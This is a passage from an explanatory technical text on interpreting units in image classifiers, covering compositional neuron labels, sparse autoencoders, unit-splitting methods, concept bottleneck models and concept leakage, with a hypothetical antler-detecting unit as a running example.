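Pooling can also make the weights learned for an object resemble those learned for its parts. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. When the weights were trained to mark the object, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When they were trained to classify whole photographs from pooled values, the closest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). A photograph that contains a muzzle nearly always contains a dog or a similar animal, and pooling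 removes position, so the part and the whole need similar weights. For the same reason, "deer" and "antler" should be hard to separate in pooled features.

The weights show how well an outside observer can read a concept from the layer, but these results don't establish how the network itself combines its filters, since the next layer may use other combinations.

### What people call the features

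The concepts in these experiments came from a fixed list. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let five people choose their own concepts in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. The pictures showed 12 bird species. For each species, a small second network had compressed the classifier's 4,096 features into five with almost no loss of accuracy, so the study concerns learned combinations of features rather than raw units.

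For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the positive evidence for the species. Annotators saw pictures highlighting the part of the bird each of these features depended on, but not which feature it was. They sorted the pictures into groups and named the groups.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared the groups with the features using a measure called purity. If seven of the ten pictures in a group called "wing" come from feature 1 and three from feature 2, the group's purity is 0.7. On average, about two thirds of the pictures in a group came from its main feature, but only about half the pictures from a feature belonged to its most common group. So one feature usually covered several named things, and pictures of the same named thing usually came from more than one feature.

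Even these figures may make the results look better than they are. Purity was highest for the northern fulmar, at 0.90, but its 60 photographs had only 73 highlighted pictures in total. If the same feature was responsible for one highlighted picture in every photograph, it would account for 60 of the 73, and random groups would reach a purity of about 0.82.

The annotators left 20% to 40% of the pictures unnamed for most species, usually because the highlighted area looked like noise. Some of their names were conjunctions, such as "Wing and Eye". When the researchers matched two annotators' groups of pictures one to one, the matches covered 78% of the pictures that both had named. This rose to 91% when one group could match several smaller ones. Some pictures that one person named "Eye" were named "Head and Wing" by another. The annotators agreed with each other better than their concepts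 agreed with the features, which suggests that careless naming is not the main reason for the poor fit.

The evidence for a whole species usually combined features. In one annotator's naming, the evidence for a Laysan albatross was both "eye" and "close wing" in 57% of the photographs, and just one of the two in only 13%.

### Logical labels for a unit

If one word rarely fits a unit, a phrase might. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts. Their search works as follows:

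1. Calculate the unit's IoU with every single concept, as Network Dissection does.
2. Keep the ten best concepts.
3. Extend each of them with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
4. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

This is called a beam search. It is a short cut, because there are about 12 billion formulas with up to three concepts.

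The operators apply to each pixel separately. Antler pixels on a deer can have both labels, so "deer AND antler" would pick out antlers that belong to a deer and leave out antlers mounted on a wall. Pixel labels can therefore express the relation between a part and its object. But "deer AND fence" would cover almost nothing, even in a photograph that shows both, because few pixels are labeled both deer and fence. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for later work.

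Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula, which included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. Another unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas:

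| What the formula seemed to describe | Units |
|---|---|
| One idea, with related words (such as towers) | 50 |
| One idea, with unrelated words | 28 |
| A concept with an exclusion | 10 |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 |

For example, the seemingly unrelated objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which the collection has no label for. Only 10 of the 128 were exclusions, the clearest cases of compositional concepts in single units.

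Mu and Andreas also found that the better a formula fitted a unit, the more accurate the network tended to be on pictures that activated the unit. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and it might arise because pictures with clear, familiar objects are easier both to label and to classify. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, and the units that simple formulas fitted best tended to track crude shortcuts, such as the word "nobody". So a good fit doesn't show that a unit helps the network, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

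One of the interventions on the pictures involved a unit for water that isn't blue. The unit contributed strongly to the category "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the network's prediction to "grotto". The same edit also changed the predictions of several other networks, so the result is better evidence of a bias in the training photographs than of this unit's role.

### Do longer formulas fit better because they are longer?

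Scores rise partly because the search allows longer formulas. A search that allows up to ten concepts can still return a formula with one, so raising the limit can't lower the best score. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) points out that with no limit on length, the best possible IoU would approach 1. Mu and Andreas report that the rise to 0.099 was statistically significant, but almost any rise would be, because the scores can't fall.

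It is also easy for an extra OR to help. Suppose a formula has an intersection of $I$ pixels with the unit and a union of $U$. A new concept adds $i$ pixels where the unit is active and $e$ pixels where it is not. The active pixels were already in the union, so:

$$\text{new IoU}=\frac{I+i}{U+e}$$

The new score is higher than the old one whenever $i/e$ is greater than $I/U$. At the average starting score of 0.059, adding a concept raises the IoU if the unit is active on just 6% of the concept's pixels.

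For example, suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the label "antler" covers 1,000 pixels, and 111 are in both. The IoU is 111/1,889, or 0.059. "Chandelier" covers another 200 pixels, and the unit is active on 20 of them. "Antler OR chandelier" then scores 131/2,069, or 0.063. The longer label scores higher, although the unit is inactive on 90% of the chandelier pixels. Because a unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels, an IoU of 0.06 is well above chance for a common concept. For a concept that appears in just a few pictures, a chance overlap in one patch could be enough to produce that score.

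A later comparison suggests that the improvement can be small. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on the last layer of a ResNet-18. The average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08 with the formulas. But precision (the share of the unit's active pixels that the label covered) rose only from 14% to 15%, and recall (the share of the label's pixels that activated the unit) rose from 15% to 18%. Most of the formulas used OR.

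Length can't be the whole explanation, however. A search that only found chance matches would be unlikely to pick eight kinds of sports ground for unit 106. Mu and Andreas also found that the link with accuracy became stronger as the formulas grew, which is hard to explain if the added concepts were noise. Choosing each formula on one set of pictures and scoring it on another, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their weights, would help test this.

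Even a formula that passes such a test may not describe a complex concept. "Pitch OR tennis court" lists examples of one idea, while "lipstick OR boar" describes a unit that responds to unrelated things. Testing the unit on things the formula leaves out can distinguish these cases, just as it can distinguish "cat or dog" from "mammal". For example, if the unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes detects rails, it should also respond to banisters and prison bars.

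OR makes a label broader, while AND and AND NOT make it narrower, so they are better signs of a compositional concept. They are also what a beam search is worst at finding. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length, which takes about an hour and a half per unit on a large concept list. Their comparison on formulas of up to three concepts showed that beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* report 26% for EfficientViT, a newer design. The missed formulas often involved AND or AND NOT, probably because a beam search discards any first step that scores badly alone, even if the next step would have led to a high score.

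The missed formulas were only slightly better, with an average IoU of 0.077 instead of 0.073 in the ResNet, but some had a different meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The collection has no ball pits in dining rooms, so that part of the claim was untested and the exclusion applied only to flowers. Similarly, the exclusion in "antlers AND NOT branches" would be untested for d244 unless some pictures showed antlers among branches.

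### One formula for each range of activation

Mu and Andreas described only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula to describe each range. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per formula from over an hour to under two minutes.

| Range | Average IoU | Units with an uninformative label |
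|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The labels with the highest IoU were the least informative. In the lowest activation range, most were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or very general things, and the same few recurred across many units. La Rosa and colleagues got labels of this kind in every range when they ran the search on untrained networks, so these are the labels the search returns when there is nothing to find. Yet such a label can have an IoU of 0.27, almost three times the average for ten-concept formulas in Mu and Andreas's study. A score should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained network, or from shuffled activations, over the same range.

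Above the lowest activation ranges, the formulas often became more specific as activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. A unit that adds up evidence should behave this way, because one piece of evidence is enough for a low activation but a high activation requires several. The weighted sums of concepts that Oikarinen and Weng proposed can describe such a unit in one expression, whereas a logical description needs a separate formula for each range.

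Other units responded to unrelated things in different activation ranges. Unit 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the highest activations. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as related. The remaining 15% or so had related labels in all five ranges, so they would be the best candidates for units with one clear meaning.

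### Formulas with concepts of the user's choice

All these searches, like Network Dissection, needed pictures with outlined concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, November 2025) removed this requirement. The user types any list of concepts, and a segmentation model labels the matching pixels. The formula search then runs as before.

They tested it on a scene network and on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. The table shows the average IoU for the highest range of activations.

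| Source of the labels | Scene network | Bird network |
|---|---|---|
| People's outlines of scenes | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Segmentation model with the user's list | 0.079 | 0.077 |

The bird photographs had no suitable outlines, so the first method tested the bird network on pictures of scenes. It matched one unit to "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the average for any method. A unit will respond to something in any collection of pictures, and the overlap can be large even when the concept, like "pool table", has nothing to do with the network's task.

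La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the user's list scored 4.30 for relevance, against 2.59 for the fixed list and 1.51 for the scene outlines. The fixed list scored highest on whether its concepts appeared in the active regions, with 3.83 against 3.32 for the user's list. Its labels were often just "bird" or "animal", which are rarely wrong but not very informative.

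The choice of labels affects the name a unit gets, even when the network and the pictures stay the same. In the highest range, the formulas from people's outlines and those from the user's list shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object. Others arose because the list lacked the right concept. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows but was labeled "trade name" until the researchers added the missing words.

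Someone could use this method to test d244 on "antler", but the segmentation model gives each pixel only one label from a list. If "deer" and "antler" are on the same list, no pixel can count as both, and "deer AND antler" will match nothing. La Rosa and Gilpin allow several lists, so the parts can go on one and the animals on another. The model must also tell antlers from twigs. If it labels twigs as antlers, a unit that responds to forking shapes will score well as an antler unit.

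## Can a unit be found or built that matches one concept?

Names, scores and formulas describe a unit as it is after training. If no unit in ResNet-18 tracks antlers cleanly, a researcher can look for a better direction in the same layer, split a mixed unit into parts, or train a network so that one unit tracks antlers.

### Searching for directions with a sparse autoencoder

Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled pictures to learn a direction for each concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations in two steps, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write as:

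$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $e$ is the list of a layer's activations, such as the 512 numbers from ResNet-18, and $b$ is a typical list that the encoder first subtracts from $e$. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes weighted sums of what remains, and $\sigma$ sets many of them to zero. The result, $z$, usually has several times as many entries as $e$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds an approximation of $e$ from $z$. Its columns are the dictionary, and column $k$ is the pattern that feature $k$ adds to the layer.

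Training has to keep the reconstruction accurate while using few features at a time. The plain version minimises

$$\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of active features. Other versions simply keep the largest few entries of $z$.

The new unit is one entry $z_k$ of $z$, which is a direction in the original layer with a cut-off. Precision, recall, correlation and ablation all apply to it as before. In ResNet-18's last layer, a feature with dictionary column $d_k$ adds $z_k\,(w_c\cdot d_k)$ to the score for category $c$. This contribution is worth checking because the autoencoder learns to rebuild activations whether or not the network uses them.

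Whether one feature covers all antlers can depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a layer has three perpendicular directions, one each for antlers, moose and red deer.

| Picture | Active features, dictionary of three | Active features, dictionary of four |
|---|---|---|
| Bull moose | Antlers, moose | Antlered moose |
| Cow moose | Moose | Moose |
| Stag | Antlers, red deer | Antlered red deer |
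| Hind | Red deer | Red deer |

Both dictionaries rebuild every picture exactly, but the larger one uses at most one feature per picture. If all dictionary columns have length 1, this lowers the penalty for a bull moose from 2 to about 1.41. Training therefore replaces the "antlers" feature with two narrower ones when the dictionary is large enough. Each has perfect precision for antlers, but a recall of only 50% if the species are equally common.

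The size of a real dictionary also affects how well its features match single concepts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It scored each feature with Oikarinen and Weng's correlation between predicted and real activations, using one concept per feature. For one autoencoder design, the average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.33 to 0.26 as the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 16 times the number of units. Three other designs also did worse with larger dictionaries. This could be because larger dictionaries contain narrower features that no single word fits, but they may also contain more features with no clear meaning.

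The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same data and paired the most similar features from different runs. The average similarity was 13% for the plain type, 59% for a popular later design, and 87% for a design intended to be stable. An antler feature found in one run might therefore have no close counterpart in another.

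### Do people find these features clearer than single units?

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single units with directions in a ResNet-50. They recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the study's checks. Participants did the same two-image choice task that Borowski and colleagues had used.

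They found the directions with matrix factorisation, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table of activations as the product of two tables with no negative entries. For each of 80 units, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

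| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Top and bottom images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthesised images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment is the most relevant to antlers. In the original task, participants can often succeed by noticing that the top images are all fish and the bottom ones all dogs. The second experiment makes this harder by matching the categories, although Colin and colleagues could match them only partly. The directions had a larger advantage in deeper layers, where an antler unit would be.

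The advantage is real, but it comes from comparing a whole unit with the most common pattern among the unit's own top images. Nobody tested the other nine directions, which might have been much less clear. The task also measures whether the top images look alike, which Colin and colleagues call "visual coherence" rather than interpretability.

They also set each unit or direction to zero on its 300 most activating images. Removing a direction lowered the network's score more than removing a unit did, except in the first group of layers. This shows that the network uses the directions, but the comparison is a little unfair because a direction can cover many units, and removing it can take much more out of the layer than removing one unit. Random directions spread over as many units would have been a useful control.

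In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 sparse autoencoders, training one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three vision transformers and three image collections. To score a feature, they cut its top photographs into a 4-by-4 grid and captioned each square with an AI model. They used a language model to guess the concept from the captions and activations for five of these photographs, then to predict from that guess the activations on five more top photographs and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

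| Type of autoencoder | Features active on each patch | Variation reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

An autoencoder can rebuild nearly everything in a layer with features that are hard to explain. The scores also did not agree with a separate measure of how similar a feature's strongly activating images are. But this is weaker evidence against sparse features than it looks, because a description with half of its features active on every patch is hardly sparse, and the type with by far the fewest active features scored best. The main comparison also leaves out the original units, which might have scored even lower.

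Captions are another weak point, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Their captioning model had to describe the textures, shapes and colours in a small square, so an antler might well become "thin brown branching shapes", and the language model would then guess "branches". In a small survey, most people correctly named one feature "branches" and another "water", but they had more trouble predicting where the "branches" feature would be active. Their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.51 with the real values, compared with 0.66 for the language model's.

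For ResNet-18, a sparse autoencoder could find an antler feature that is cleaner than d244, provided the layer represents antlers separately from horns and branches. But the researcher can't specify that feature in advance, and has to train the autoencoder, search its dictionary, and then repeat the process with other seeds and sizes. Searching 4,096 features instead of 512 units also gives eight times as many chances of a lucky match, so testing on held-out pictures, which the deer study lacked, becomes even more important.

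### Clustering a unit's top images

A more targeted approach starts from a unit that already looks promising. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated a unit in Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. They grouped the images by the activations of all 2,048 channels in the unit's layer, discarded outliers and groups with fewer than five images, and averaged the activations within each remaining group. Each average, scaled to length 1, is a *concept vector*.

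Unit 35's top images showed apples, sports fields and a few net-like patterns. The net group was too small to keep, so the unit yielded two vectors. Across the whole collection, images of apples ranked highest along one vector and images of sports fields ranked highest along the other. Eight people, three of them experts, always picked out an image that came from a different vector, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time.

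The number of vectors depends on how far apart two groups must be before the program separates them. Unit 1, which responded to underwater scenes, split into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral at one setting, but stayed whole at a looser one. O'Mahony and colleagues see this as a way to choose how fine the concepts should be, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously. The same unit could therefore yield either "antlers" or several kinds of antler, depending on the distance the researcher picks.

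The outliers are a bigger concern because only 52 of unit 35's top 100 images remained after the clean-up, so the two vectors describe about half of even its strongest responses. Averaging also keeps any activation the images share with all other images. For example, two groups with average activations of (4, 4, 1, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 1) have directions with an overlap of 0.97, although the last two numbers separate the groups completely. Subtracting the layer's overall average first would help.

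Concept vectors also leave the unit unchanged. They are new directions across the whole layer, and unit 35 still passes its responses to both apples and sports fields to the next layer through the same weights.

### Splitting a unit without changing the network

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", does divide the unit. Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's strongest activations by their causes in the layer before:

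1. Collect the image patches or positions that activate the unit most.
2. For each one, multiply every input from the previous layer by its weight, which gives that input's contribution to the activation.
3. Group the cases with similar patterns of contributions. The clustering program decides how many groups there are.
4. Make one subunit per group. If an input matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, their subunits share its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.
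5. Add the subunits together and pass the total on to the rest of the network.

Suppose a unit responds to both antlers and candelabras, and its strongest activations form two groups.

| Input | Original weight | Antler subunit | Candelabra subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking shape | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candle flame | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An antlered head with a forking shape of 1 and fur of 1 gives 2 on the antler subunit and 1 on the other. A candelabra with a forking shape of 1 and a flame of 1 gives 1 on the antler subunit and 2 on the other. The subunits add up to 3 for each picture, the same value the original unit had, so the rest of the network behaves the same. The antler subunit separates the two pictures, which the original unit couldn't do, but it isn't pure, because it also has a value of 1 for the candelabra and for a bear with no antlers.

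The table compares DUNE with the original units and three kinds of autoencoder. The correlations come from the single-concept test described above, and the accuracies are for ImageNet categories. ConvNeXt V2 is the only convolutional network in the study.

| Method | Correlation, DINOv2 | Accuracy, DINOv2 | Correlation, ConvNeXt V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.10 | 84.3% | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.30 | 82.1% | 0.30 |
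| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.33 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.33 | 81.3% | 0.19 |
| DUNE | 0.34 | 84.3% | 0.19 |

On DINOv2, DUNE more than tripled the correlation without lowering accuracy. Splitting the weights at random gave a correlation of only 0.13, so most of the gain comes from the grouping. On ConvNeXt V2, the correlation barely changed, although the top images became much more alike. Two of the autoencoders did far better on ConvNeXt V2 and lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Results for a network like ResNet-18, which is also convolutional, would probably be closer to those for ConvNeXt V2 than to those for DINOv2.

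Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether a model that writes captions for photographs uses the subunits. For each target object, such as a cake, they found all the subunits that supported a "yes" answer to whether the object was in the picture, and set them to zero. The object disappeared from 69% of the captions, while 56% of the other objects remained. Zeroing the original units instead removed the target from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. These interventions remove groups of subunits, so they don't show that any one subunit stands for "cake". DUNE splits each unit separately, and several units can each produce a subunit for the same concept.

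DUNE can't yet split d244 because it works only on layers where each output depends on a single position in the previous layer. ResNet-18's last layer uses 3-by-3 filters and then adds a shortcut. Each filter still computes a weighted sum, so DUNE's arithmetic should extend to its 4,608 inputs. The shortcut is harder to handle because it adds a single number from an earlier unit. If that number already mixes antlers with something else, the split has to start in an earlier layer. An earlier method by some of the same researchers does split convolutional channels, but it needs labels and leaves an uninterpretable remainder.

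Splitting d244 could help if it mixes antlers with something unrelated. But if it responds to all thin forking shapes, splitting it might produce the groups "forks with fur nearby" and "forks with sky nearby", and neither would be an antler unit.

### Giving the concept its own unit in training

The remaining route is to decide in advance which unit will represent antlers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, shrink one layer of a network until it has exactly one unit per concept on a list. Everything after that layer sees only those units. Training then minimises

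$$\text{category error}+\lambda\sum_j \text{error on concept } j$$

so each unit has to predict its own concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, likens the result to the local codes of brain research, and names the need for concept labels as one of the method's main limitations.

Koh and colleagues tested three ways of training. *Joint* training learns everything at once, using the formula above. *Sequential* training learns the concept units first and then trains the rest of the network on their outputs. *Independent* training teaches the rest of the network from the true concept labels instead. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the results were:

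| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The researchers measured the ordinary network's attribute errors using the best weighted sums of its units that they could learn after training. Training a network on the concepts cut those errors by about two thirds but lowered species accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the joint version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

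Even with an average attribute error of 3%, the "antler" unit could fail. If 2% of photographs show antlers, a unit that is never active has an error of only 2%. The bird labels were also noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. Doing the same for red deer would label all of them as antlered or none of them, and the "antler" unit would learn to recognise species. An antler unit needs a label for each photograph, and the photographs should include many does and many stags that have shed their antlers.

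*Concept whitening* needs fewer labels. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one of a trained network's rescaling steps with a new module. The module first shifts and rescales the layer's activations so that every axis has an average of zero and the axes are uncorrelated. It then rotates the axes so that example pictures of each concept score as high as possible on the axis reserved for that concept. The examples can come from a separate collection, so ImageNet doesn't need labels for concepts such as antlers. Chen and colleagues report accuracy similar to the original network's after at most one more pass through the training data.

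However, the rotation gives every concept an axis, even if the layer can't represent that concept. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis tracked white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis seemed to track warm colours. An "antler" axis placed in too early a layer might track brown lines against the sky.

Keeping the axes uncorrelated also makes them fit less well when concepts tend to appear together. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 photographs show deer and 200 of those deer have antlers. The two labels have a correlation of 0.70, so two uncorrelated axes can't both match them perfectly. If the axes match equally well, each can have a correlation of at most about 0.93 with its label. This loss is modest but grows as the labels become more correlated.

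### Information that leaks through a named unit

Labels control what a unit must contain, but not what else it contains. Suppose a network has to recognise deer species, and its "antler" unit takes these values:

| Picture | "Antler" unit |
|---|---|
| Bull moose | 0.95 |
| Stag | 0.75 |
| Cow moose | 0.25 |
| Hind | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit is right about antlers every time. But its exact value also contains information about the species, which the next layer can use. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) was among the first papers to raise such doubts. It found that bottleneck concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

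In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only images of other digits. The correct label was always "no", so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network given only the two units' outputs told odd from even 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The output of the unit for 4 depends on how much an image resembles a 4, which differs from digit to digit. The units were trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so joint training isn't the only cause of this extra information.

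Leaving concepts off the list makes the problem worse. In another test, the category depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. A network given the true labels for those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the missing concept. Adding a spare unit didn't reliably remove that information from them. Whitening didn't prevent leakage either, partly because two axes can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

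Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the final category from leakage about other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the condition for the first kind as:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another, $C_i$ is the true label for concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ is the unit's output, and $Y$ is the category. If the unit gives more information about the category than the true label does, extra information about the category has leaked into the unit. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including missing concepts and too little weight on concept errors. The joint training that recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds also allows the most leakage, so some of that recovery may have come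 from leakage.

The surest remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 and train the rest of the network on the true concept labels. The later layers then learn to use only the concept, and Parisini and colleagues count such models as free of leakage by definition. On the bird photographs, a similar method called independent training had an error rate 6.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. Mahinpei and colleagues add that when later layers learn from the units' outputs, a large enough set of on/off units can still reveal a lot about a picture, even if the concepts are meaningless. A single antler unit could reveal much less.

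An ordinary concept bottleneck requires only that the concept can be predicted from the unit. Another remedy, proposed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to require also that the unit's value can be predicted from the concept, so that the unit can't carry extra information about the species.

Of the three routes, only training lets a researcher choose a concept in advance, such as "antler", and expect to get a unit for it. Training requires labelled photographs. A simple check for leakage is to test whether the unit's activation still predicts the species when every photograph shows antlers. Because training produces a new network, the unit, like one retrained from an analyst's drags, is not evidence of whether the original ResNet-18 had learned "antler" without being trained to.
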